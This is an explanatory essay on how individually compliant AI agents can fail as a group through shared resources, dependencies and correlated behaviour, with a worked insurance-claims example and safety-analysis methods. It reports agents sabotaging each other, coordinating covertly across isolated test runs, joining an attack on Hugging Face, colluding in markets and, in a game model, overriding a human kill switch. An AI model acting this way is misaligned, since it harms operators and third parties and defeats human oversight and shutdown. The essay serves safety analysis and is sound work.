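# System-Level Failures Among Compliant AI Agents: Monitoring Aggregate Behaviour and Shared Resources

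## What it means for compliant agents to fail as a group

A system-level failure is a harmful outcome that several AI agents produce together and that can't be explained by any one of them breaking a rule. The agents may use up a shared resource, pass a mistake from one to the next, or all react to the same signal in the same way. People who run agents usually control them one at a time, through permissions, spending limits and tests before release. The group can still fail even when all of these controls work. The idea of system-level failure is older than AI agents and comes largely from the study of industrial accidents.

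### Agents, links and compliance

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result, and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines agents by this loop, which excludes a model that answers one prompt or that software leads through a fixed series of steps. The report also counts every running copy separately, so ten copies of one design, each with its own task and memory, are ten agents.

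A link is any channel through which one agent can affect another, such as a message, a shared file or a market price. Linked agents need not have any information about each other. Some links are dependencies, meaning one agent needs another's output, or the state another leaves behind, to do its own task.

A compliant agent stays within the rules, permissions and limits set for it individually. It can still make mistakes, such as misreading a document or choosing a poor plan, as long as it does only what its operator allows.

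One way to recognise a failure that belongs to the group is to use the three conditions that Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) give in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* for what they call emergent systemic risk: tests of a single model cannot reveal it, it arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and it makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own, but the conditions are easy to apply to a small case.

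Suppose ten agents share a customer database that can handle 600 calls a minute, and the operator allows each agent 100. Six agents running at their limit use all of the capacity. If all ten do so, they make 1,000 calls a minute, and the database slows down or rejects calls. Yet each agent's log shows no violation, and testing any one agent alone would not have revealed the problem, because a single agent at its limit leaves 500 calls a minute unused.

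An operator who expects the agents to be busy at different times has a reason to set the limit at 100, even though the service can't support all ten agents at that level at once. A limit of 60 would prevent overload, since ten times 60 is 600, but an agent working alone at night could then use only a tenth of the service's capacity, and the remaining capacity would go unused.

One could object that the fault lies in the rule, and that the agents' compliance with a bad rule is beside the point. For this example that is fair. But to pick 60 the operator has to know how many agents there are and how much the service can bear. Both are facts about the group, and nobody would find the mistake by studying one agent more closely. (There is a formal counterpart: *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a proof that agents which cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it by combining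 what they can do.)

### Three routes to failure

**Contention** occurs when agents together want more of a shared resource than there is, or want the same part of it at once. The overloaded database is a clear example, but the resource could also be computing power, money, a file or the time of the people who review the agents' work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with finite bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million job requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. Contention can also end in deadlock, where each agent holds something another needs and none releases it.

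**Dependency** lets gaps or errors in one agent's work carry over into another's. Reid and colleagues give an invented but ordinary example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually correct, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither agent exceeded its permissions. The same thing happens in the running example if the overloaded database rejects some of one agent's calls, the agent saves an incomplete table, and a second agent bases a forecast on it.

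**Correlated behaviour** means that agents make the same choice at the same time without agreeing to, often because they run on the same model. Suppose each of the ten agents makes its full 100 calls in 20% of minutes and is idle in the rest. Average demand is then 200 calls a minute, a third of capacity. If the agents' busy minutes fall independently, demand exceeds capacity only when seven or more are busy at once, which happens in about 0.09% of minutes, or roughly once every 19 hours. If a common signal sets off all ten together, demand exceeds capacity in 20% of minutes. Average demand and each agent's own pattern of use are the same in both cases. Real agents can make very similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same moment to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name.

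The routes to group failure reinforce each other. When agents' behaviour is correlated, they compete for a resource that is ample on average, and an agent that loses out may hand incomplete work to the next.

### Where rule-breaking comes in

If one of the ten agents ignored its limit and made 700 calls a minute, the database would also fail. That would be an ordinary breach, visible in the agent's own log, and stopping that agent would fix it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its four-level scheme for diagnosing failures. The third level covers an agent that violates authorisation, honesty, privacy or other requirements. The fourth covers reliability lost through the network of agents or its governance, for example when errors cascade or agents depend too heavily on each other.

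The distinction is clear in theory, but incidents often fall on both sides of it. Prompted by behaviour it had seen in real deployments, Anthropic gave three agents the task of moving the same piece of software from Python to another language. Each agent had a different target language and, at first, no information about the others. The agents soon treated each other as saboteurs and responded with sabotage of their own, disabling each other's accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed the competing programs.

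One way to analyse such a case is to ask what harm would remain if no agent had broken the rules. The three agents would still have had incompatible assignments for the same piece of software, and at least two would have failed. This contention came from whoever assigned the tasks, whereas the locked accounts and malicious scripts were the agents' own misconduct. An operator who addressed only the misconduct would leave the incompatible assignments in place.

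The kinds seem to mix for two main reasons. First, conditions in the group can make violations more likely, as the incompatible assignments did. Delegation may have a similar effect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which violations of authorisation rose with the number of times a task was passed down some centralised hierarchies, even where the agents completed more of their tasks. Second, violations can spread between linked agents. Anderson makes this point in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, some of which cited their peers' actions as a reason to carry on.

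A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is harder to classify. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into subtasks that looked harmless and had separate agents carry them out. Each agent might pass as compliant if judged only by its own subtask. The harm appeared only when the subtasks were combined, but a person had planned that combination, whereas nobody intends the database to overload. Anderson takes the case as evidence that safety properties often fail to carry over from agents to groups. That seems right, though the defences against an attacker differ from those against an accident.

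### Where the idea comes from

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly reaches others. The accidents he describes do involve failures in the parts, usually several, which are trivial individually but interact in ways nobody foresaw.

The trade magazine Control quotes Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on the safety of software-heavy systems, as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem lies in the design of the system and the interaction of its components. Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP, covers both accidents in which a component breaks and accidents in which working components interact badly. In a passage quoted in *System safety* (2018), Leveson treats safety as a problem of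 control, where engineers had treated it as a problem of reliability. Making each of the ten agents perfectly reliable at staying under 100 calls would not prevent the overload, but a constraint on the total would. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and concludes that checks on each component cannot replace checks on the system.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, gave the AI version of the problem its most widely used vocabulary. They sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve:

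- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It covers any result that leaves room to make one party better off at no cost to the others, so an exhausted fishery counts as well as a war.
- Collusion is cooperation where people did not want any, as when competing sellers keep prices high.

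Their own experiment on miscoordination shows how compliant agents can fail together. They trained one model on the American convention of moving right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. Each model did what it had been trained to do, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, since superseded, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. But even a more capable agent can't know from its ability alone which convention a stranger will follow.

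Hammond and colleagues' scheme explains failures in terms of the agents' goals, which may make it awkward for an operator to use. The overloaded database is miscoordination if the ten agents work for one team on one project, and conflict if they work for ten teams that each want their own job done first. The traffic and error messages would look the same in both cases. Contention, dependency and correlated behaviour describe what happens between agents whatever their goals, so they relate more directly to what an operator can measure.

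Later in 2025, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, stated the central claim as "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Its report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), makes this claim about a favourable setting, in which one organisation configures and deploys every agent, so the failure needs no attacker or outsider. The report describes six ways of failing, including errors that cascade from agent to agent, weaknesses shared by agents on similar models, and individually sensible aims that give a poor result for all. These three correspond fairly well to dependency, correlated behaviour and contention. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Germany, worked through similar scenarios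 for electricity grids and social welfare. Scenarios can show that a failure is possible, but not how often to expect it.

### How common linked agents are

Ordinary organisations still rarely connect groups of agents deliberately. For their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Companies had several agents but were not building systems to connect them. Coding tools were an exception, since a lead agent may start worker agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole original request, so misunderstandings are unlikely. The consultation was small, with ten people thanked in the report, and describes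 practice in mid-2026.

Larger surveys give broadly similar results. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at American organisations between April and June 2026, and 15% placed their organisation at the stage of scaled, orchestrated use of many agents. Another 43% were expanding their use of agents across functions, and 42% were testing small numbers or had a few deployments. All the organisations were already at least piloting agents, so the share at the scaled stage must be lower among businesses in general. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of 20 case studies, and that 92.5% of the deployed systems in its survey served people rather than other software. Its data date from April to November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

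These figures do not count the links between agents. Reid and colleagues add that productivity agents working for different people in one organisation may interact through shared documents, calendars or codebases. Nobody designed those interactions, so a question about orchestrated systems would probably miss them. The ten agents in the running example could well be ten employees' assistants that query the same database. Consumer agents further increase the number of agents that could interact. *What a group of AI agents talked about* (The Indian Express, October 2026) reported that agents still deal mainly with people one-on-one, but that Meta's personal assistant Muse had passed 500,000 users in its first week.

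It is much less clear how often such unplanned links already lead to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, warned in February that errors can spread between agents and that agents that share a base model or tools may fail together. It also said that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems is limited.

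## Why checking each agent does not show that the group is safe

There is little evidence from deployed systems, but the case against relying on checks of single agents rests mostly on logic. An operator who tests agents one by one learns how each behaves alone, but not how their behaviour combines, which also determines whether the group is safe. Most published tests cover agents on their own. In August 2026 Anderson found only two exceptions in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. One was a set of basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing simulated businesses.

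### Limits on a shared total

Suppose n agents share a resource with capacity C, and agent i may use up to cᵢ of it. If every agent complies, the most they can use together is the sum of their limits. Compliance therefore guarantees that demand stays within capacity only if

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ C.

If the sum is larger than C, some pattern of fully compliant behaviour overloads the resource, though the pattern may be rare.

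In the running example, limits of 60 calls a minute satisfy the condition exactly. The limits needn't be equal, so the operator could give one busy agent 240 calls and the other nine 40 each. But adding an eleventh agent with a limit of 60 would remove the guarantee, even though every past check on the first ten is still correct. Per-minute limits also allow bursts. If all ten agents send their 60 calls in the first second of a minute, each keeps to its limit, but the database receives 600 calls in one second.

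The guarantee also wastes capacity. When only three of the ten agents are active, limits of 60 let them make 180 calls between them, and 70% of the service stays idle however much work is waiting. This happens because the fixed limits have to be low enough to be safe when all ten agents are busy. Flexible quotas can recover some of the lost capacity, but then something has to track the agents' total use.

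*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example of the same loss. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1, and the best outcome is that the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent's rule must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, both rules must forbid 1, which leaves only the outcome in which both choose 0. But if the second agent commits to 0, the first can safely choose 1, which produces the best outcome.

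### Harm that needs several parts

Some harms depend on which capabilities are combined, regardless of quantity. Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* proves a theorem about these harms. In Spera's model, a capability is anything an agent can do or obtain, and rules define which capabilities together produce another. An agent counts as safe if it has no forbidden capabilities and cannot gain any by applying the rules repeatedly.

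The theorem states that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. In the simplest case, one agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and a single rule produces a forbidden capability f from the two together. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records and another to publish pages on the company's website. Neither can publish customer records by itself. But if they share a folder, the records may be published if the first agent just saves a report containing them where the second looks for material.

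The theorem depends on some rules requiring more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, any chain leading to f would start from a single capability, and the agent that had it could follow the chain alone, so checking that agent would reveal the danger. The theorem also applies only where a link lets the agents pool their capabilities. An operator can test for the problem by combining the capabilities of all linked agents and applying the rules to the combined set, which a computer can do quickly. Writing down all the rules is harder, and a missing rule can make a dangerous combination look safe.

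Spera assumes that agents keep capabilities once they gain them. This is reasonable for information and permanent permissions. It fits the overloaded database poorly, because agents use up calls and the supply renews every minute. The assumption may also overstate the danger when one permission expires before the other begins.

Joint requirements seem to be common. Spera reports them in 42.6% of 900 tool-use records from two public datasets (47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other). An automated rule did much of the labelling, and a replication on two more datasets was still pending in March 2026. The figure covers ordinary steps that need several things at once, as a travel itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel. It doesn't measure harms or cover groups of agents, so it doesn't show how often a joint requirement leads to something forbidden.

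Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The same effect occurs in Horn clauses (logical rules of the form "if all of these, then that") and in some Petri nets (diagrams of processes that start once all their inputs are present). Security engineers have also dealt for decades with attackers who combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, which is a reason for some caution about how useful the paper makes them sound. This has little bearing on the theorem, which anyone can verify from the minimal case.

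People have also exploited this gap deliberately, by splitting harmful work into parts that each look innocent.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Testing an agent alone can also mislead, because agents behave differently around other agents. Cheating, for instance, can spread from one agent to another, but an agent's behaviour can change even without a bad example.

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gave a reason to expect corrigibility from an agent that is unsure what people want. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. If the person judges well, waiting is best, because the person will stop a harmful action and let a good one go ahead.

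*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that two agents that would each wait for a human's decision when alone may not wait when together. In the main example, each agent controls one of two advertising campaigns that a firm is considering. A marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent overrides the kill switch. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, and the joint profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the expected payoffs, with agent 1's first.

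| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent does slightly better by waiting (0.49 against 0.48). If both are present, an agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. If both start by waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03), and neither then gains by changing its choice. The only stable combination of fixed choices is therefore for both to override the manager.

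Whether an agent waits depends on how much value it expects to add, given what the other agent does. If its beliefs about that value follow a normal distribution, it waits only when the absolute value of its expectation is at most the variance divided by 2β, where β measures how erratically the person chooses. In the example, β is 1. Alone, agent 1 expects to add 0.48 with a variance of 1, so the threshold is 0.5 and it waits. When agent 2's campaign is already running, agent 1's campaign would take 40% of the budget from it. Agent 1 then expects to add about 0.38, but the variance is only 0.32, so the threshold drops to 0.16 and agent 1 acts.

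When the joint value is the sum of the separate values, the other agent's choice does not affect the calculation, and agents that wait when alone also wait when together. Small departures from this sum can change the result. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action would wait when alone, but it stops waiting if running both actions adds 0.15, because 0.55 exceeds 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under several other ways of combining the values.

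Agents can reach a worse joint result without thinking badly of each other's projects. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence systems, which each get 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does better by matching the other's choice, so expecting the other to act is enough to make both act and get 3 instead of 6.

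These are mathematical models, and the paper reports no experiments with language models. The main analysis covers two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs. An older paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), is more hopeful. It gives particular cases in which designers can make several agents corrigible by making them uncertain about the situation they are in. Strictly speaking, an agent that overrides a kill switch is no longer compliant. But the model gives reason to doubt individual shutdown tests, since an agent could pass one alone, without any deception, and fail the same test with other agents present.

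### When safe parts make a safe whole

Engineers can use assume-guarantee contracts to draw a conclusion about a whole system from checks on its parts. Each contract states what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as that assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that assumes a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

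For such contracts to make a group safe, each agent must keep its guarantee whenever its assumption holds. Another agent's guarantee or a fact about the environment must secure each assumption, and the guarantees together must imply that the group is safe. Only the first requirement concerns agents individually. In the running example, each agent guarantees at most 60 calls, the database assumes at most 600 in total, and the sum condition connects the two. Similarly, the agent that reads customer records could guarantee never to save personal data in the shared folder, and the agent that publishes pages could rely on that guarantee. The booking for the Sydney conference went wrong partly because the booking agent needed a departure airport and nothing required the chatbot to supply one.

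Contracts are harder to check when agents rely on each other. If A promises to behave as long as B does, and B promises the same about A, neither has broken its promise if both misbehave. Adalat and colleagues therefore check all the promises together. They start from a safe state and verify that every combination of permitted actions leads to another safe state from which the agents can continue.

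One of their test environments is a grid with two doors, each of which stays open only while an agent stands on a plate. A third agent, the runner, must reach a goal and always have a way back until it gets there. The other two agents promise to stay on their plates, and the runner relies on this when it goes through the doors. The method needs a finite model of the environment that captures everything relevant to safety, and the search can be long. In the largest cases, it covered up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified up to 390. The test environments were small simulations, and an operator is unlikely to have a comparable model of a language model with web access.

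Because language models rarely allow a guarantee without exceptions, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. Its design is for a single agent and checks the agent's plan, then the situation in which it is about to act, then the execution. Each layer assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds. The probability that all three guarantees hold is the product of each one's probability given those before it. An operator who knows only the separate probabilities can still add up the chances of failure to get a lower bound. If each guarantee has a 99% chance of holding, all three hold with a probability of at least 97%. The same calculation for ten agents at 99% each gives at least 90%, but for a hundred agents the lower bound is zero, so it provides no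 assurance.

Formal guarantees for agents are at an early stage. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that no approach gave sound and complete guarantees while also handling large problems, faithfully capturing what people meant, and keeping agents useful. Even writing the contracts may be difficult. On one benchmark in the review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review's main search ended in May 2026, so newer models may do better.

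### Bad rules and ordinary engineering

Badly written rules can explain the database case, but they are a weaker explanation where no set of separate rules would be adequate. In three of Adalat and colleagues' six environments, independent rules could not secure the chosen safety goal. If a runner's rule must hold whatever the door-holders do, the runner can never go through a door, because a holder might step off the plate. The fallback rule in the experiments kept the runner out of the doorways. In a simulated warehouse, two robots sometimes had to make matching moves in the same step, and a rule for one robot alone could leave it with no permitted move.

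It seems fair to count a promise between agents as a rule, as the sceptic might, but nobody can judge whether that rule is adequate by examining one agent, so checking each agent still does not show that the group is safe. An agent may also be unable to follow a rule about the group. For example, it can't keep the total under 600 calls without knowing how many the others are making.

A group of agents can produce a bad result even when each agent's instructions look sensible. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided up products or competed less without being told to. Each agent pursued the goal it had, but the outcome was not what the designers intended. The paper concludes that designers should also shape the agents' environment, including what others can observe and which actions are penalised. Because the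 paper is theoretical, it supports this recommendation less well than its account of the problem.

Reading each agent's instructions may also fail to reveal what the group is doing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a common type of learning system with two parts, a critic trained to predict rewards accurately and an actor trained to score well with the critic. Neither part is trained to maximise the reward itself, but together they behave as if they were.

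Engineers who build distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network, already deal with most of these problems, including overload, deadlock and permissions that combine badly. An operator should first try established remedies such as quotas, locks and contracts. The sum condition would be the same if the ten agents were conventional programs.

These remedies work best on parts with specified behaviour, but a language model can produce different plans from the same instruction. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so the steps are not the independent samples that standard statistical guarantees require. The operator also has to estimate the probabilities again whenever a developer updates the model. Parts that run on the same model may also fail together. If the aim is that no part ever fails, an estimate that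 assumes independence is then too cautious. But the database is overloaded only when many agents are busy at once, so assuming independence there underestimates the risk.

Links between agents are also less predictable than connections between servers. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs that were meant to be independent. In the advertising example, agents override the manager more or less because they expect other agents to do so. A conventional server doesn't respond to a shutdown command that way.

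Bensalem and colleagues consider extending their contracts to several agents the most important unfinished work in the area. The extended contracts would have to cover messages between agents and trace each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

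## Listing the links and shared resources in a planned system

A contract between agents can cover only the links that somebody has noticed, so before a group of agents starts work, its operator needs a written list of the agents, the ways each can affect the others, and the resources they share. For a small system, this list fits on a page or two. Most of the effort goes into asking people in different departments what their agents use.

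Organisations often acquire groups of agents piecemeal. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe departments that automate their work independently, even though the work crosses between them. An agent in human resources processes a new employee, who then needs computer access from the IT department's agents and a salary from the finance department's. Each department could map its own part correctly and still leave out the links between departments.

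### How to make the map

1. List every agent and the person who answers for it. Count running copies separately, and include any agents that a listed agent can start by itself.
2. List the direct links, through which one agent sends another a message, a form or a task. Note what the receiving agent does if nothing arrives.
3. List the indirect links, such as files, queues, calendars, code repositories and prices. For each one, write down which agents can change it and which can read it.
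4. List each shared resource with its capacity, how it renews, and who can see how much is left. Include the time of the people who check the agents' work.
5. Record which agents have the same model, the same prompt (their standing instructions) or the same login credentials.
6. For every link and resource, ask what happens if every agent acts within its rules at once.

Listing the resources that agents share is easier than going through the agents in pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400, but a folder that all of them use takes up one line in the list. Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate" for the medium that makes links possible, such as a network or a file system, and argue that organisations have to govern it as well as the links.

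The renewal period in step 4 determines how long a shortage can last. An agent that hits a per-minute limit waits less than a minute, but a team that uses up a daily allowance at noon has none left until the next day.

Agents that use the same model may make the same choice at the same moment. If agents share credentials, the logs may not show which agent acted or on whose behalf. A supplier that sets limits by account will also count all the agents on one account as a single user.

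The question in step 6 covers more than total demand. Two agents may try to change the same record, or one may read it while another is still editing it. An agent that does nothing is also within its rules, so the question also includes what the other agents do when an output they expect never comes.

### A claims office with four agents

Suppose an insurer's claims office plans to run four agents. The intake agent opens a record for each new claim, the assessment agent calculates and approves payments, the fraud agent marks suspicious claims, and the letters agent writes to customers. The head of customer service owns the intake and letters agents, the head of claims owns the assessment agent, and the head of the fraud team owns the fraud agent.

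All four agents use the same database. They also look up addresses, repair prices and past claims through an outside data service, which allows the office 2,000 calls a day. Each agent may make up to 800. Two human reviewers check large payments, suspicious claims and replies to complaints, and each can properly check 40 cases a day. The assessment agent may send them up to 60 cases a day, the fraud agent 40 and the letters agent 20.

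| Link, resource or common feature | Agents | Capacity and renewal | Who can see its level | If every agent acts within its rules at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim summaries | Intake writes, assessment reads | No fixed limit | Not applicable | The assessment agent fills gaps in a summary with guesses |
| Claims database | All four | One agent at a time can edit a record | Database administrator | Agents wait for each other, and a letter may quote a payment that is about to change |
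| Fraud marks in the database | Fraud writes, assessment reads | No fixed limit | Not applicable | The assessment agent takes a missing mark to mean that the claim is clear |
| Daily call budget | All four | 2,000 calls, renewed at midnight | Head of customer service, the next morning | The limits add up to 3,200 calls, so the budget can run out |
| Reviewers' time | Assessment, fraud and letters | 80 cases each working day | The reviewers | Up to 120 cases arrive, and the backlog grows by 40 a day |
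| Same model | Assessment and fraud | Not applicable | Not applicable | Both agents may accept the same forged invoice |
| Same login | Intake and letters | Not applicable | Not applicable | The log does not show which agent changed a record |

If all four agents work steadily at their limits from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., they make 400 calls an hour and use up the budget by 2 p.m. The fraud agent can then no longer look up past claims, so it marks nothing. If the assessment agent already has the repair prices it needs, it finds no fraud marks and approves the payments. No agent has exceeded a limit, but the office has paid claims that nobody checked for fraud.

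The budget and the fraud marks are on separate lines of the table, and neither line alone shows this outcome, so it helps to reread the last column and check how each entry would affect the other lines. Here the problem is easy to fix if the office finds it before launch. The database could record each claim as "clear", "suspicious" or "not yet checked", and block payment unless the claim is clear or a reviewer has approved it.

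Unlike the call budget, reviewers' time has no hard stop. The data service rejects call 2,001, but a reviewer with too many cases can look at each one less carefully. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex, and that this can happen long before anything visibly fails. They suggest capping each reviewer's load by period and level of risk. The map should therefore show how many cases a person can check properly, which is likely to be lower than the number they can approve.

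### Working backwards from harm with STPA

The map starts from agents and resources and works towards harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on Leveson's STAMP model of accidents, works back from harm to find unsafe control actions. These are commands that would lead to a dangerous state in a particular situation, even if no part is broken.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples of losses in which the parts worked as designed. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the motion set off the devices. The cars could not leave the ferries, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

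STPA has four steps. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the states of the whole system that could lead to them. In the claims office, one loss is money paid to fraudsters, and the dangerous state is the office paying a claim before the fraud check is complete. Second, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back.

The third step takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

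- Nobody gives the command when it is needed. The assessment agent never approves a valid claim, so the customer goes unpaid.
- Someone gives it when it causes harm. The assessment agent approves a claim that the fraud agent has not checked.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The assessment agent approves a valid claim after the legal deadline.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long. The fraud agent puts a hold on a payment and lifts it before the check is complete.

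In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons each unsafe command might occur. One reason Leveson and Thomas list is that the controller assumes a default value when expected information doesn't arrive. This leads to the same afternoon failure shown in the table. The fraud agent has no calls left to check a claim, so the claim has no mark. The assessment agent takes the missing mark as clearance and approves the unchecked claim.

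Researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied it to a published safety argument for controlling an AI system, and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used it alongside two related methods on a coding-agent scenario at an AI developer. It also found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make a correct command ineffective. In the claims office, for example, an order to stop a payment is useless once the money has been sent. Both papers used written scenarios, so they show that the method can suggest plausible failures, but not how many real ones it would catch.

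STPA's control structure can miss shared resources because it shows only commands and information. Leveson and Thomas note that it usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as two parts being close enough for fire to spread between them. It can miss a shared budget in the same way, because the letters agent can use up the fraud agent's calls without sending it anything. An analyst may still find the budget in the fourth step, but only by asking why information failed to arrive and tracing the cause back far enough.

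The basic method's other weakness is that it examines commands one at a time. The analyst can mention other agents when describing the situation, but no step requires a search through combinations. If each agent either acts or doesn't, four agents produce 16 combinations and ten produce 1,024. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends STPA to unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers. The extended method looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, and groups similar cases to keep their number manageable. Applied to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, it found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The thesis, which Leveson supervised, covers aircraft rather than language models, but the claims office has the same kind of gap, because nobody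 is responsible for ensuring that the fraud check happens before payment.

Like STPA, step 6 of the map assumes the worst case, so it can produce a long list of dangers that may never occur. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues separate identifying what could happen from measuring how likely it is and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The map covers only the first of these. An operator who thinks the four agents will never all be busy at once should write that assumption next to the budget and leave the line in, because it may stop being true when the office gets busier.

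### Checking against known risk factors

The Gradient Institute's 2026 report, by Reid and colleagues, gives a quicker check. Its tables list conditions that make failure more likely, when each applies, and which failures it can cause. One table covers agents that belong to a single organisation, and another covers agents from several organisations under common rules.

The single-organisation table would prompt useful questions about the claims office. It covers free-text messages between agents, agents built on the same model, agents that give each other work, and agents that act faster than people can review. But the failure in which agents together exhaust a shared resource appears only in the table for several organisations, under conditions such as partly conflicting goals and indirect links through a common environment.

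The placement is odd, because the report's first example of this failure is a single organisation whose agents use up a daily pool of call credits. The report allows an "organisation" to be a department or a team, so the claims office, whose agents have three owners, could count as several organisations. But an operator who took the word in its usual sense would probably stop at the first table and miss the call budget, so it is safer to go through both tables.

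Reid and colleagues describe their lists as selective. The tables also contain no quantities, so an operator can learn from them that reviewers' time is a concern, but not that 120 cases may arrive for people who can check 80. The tables work best as a check on a finished map, to find kinds of link or resource that its author missed.

### Links that nobody drew

In July 2026 OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. A diagram of the plan would have shown no links between the agents, but they got software through the same internal service, which did not keep its users' activity separate.

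METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the service on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the long transcripts and warn that the agents were often unreliable, but the existence of the link doesn't depend on the exact counts.

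These agents were not compliant. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The incident is still relevant to mapping because the link existed before any agent misused it. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, points out that the agents could see one another's activity before any of them meant to communicate. Compliant agents would have had the same link, and a fault or overload in the service could have affected all of them.

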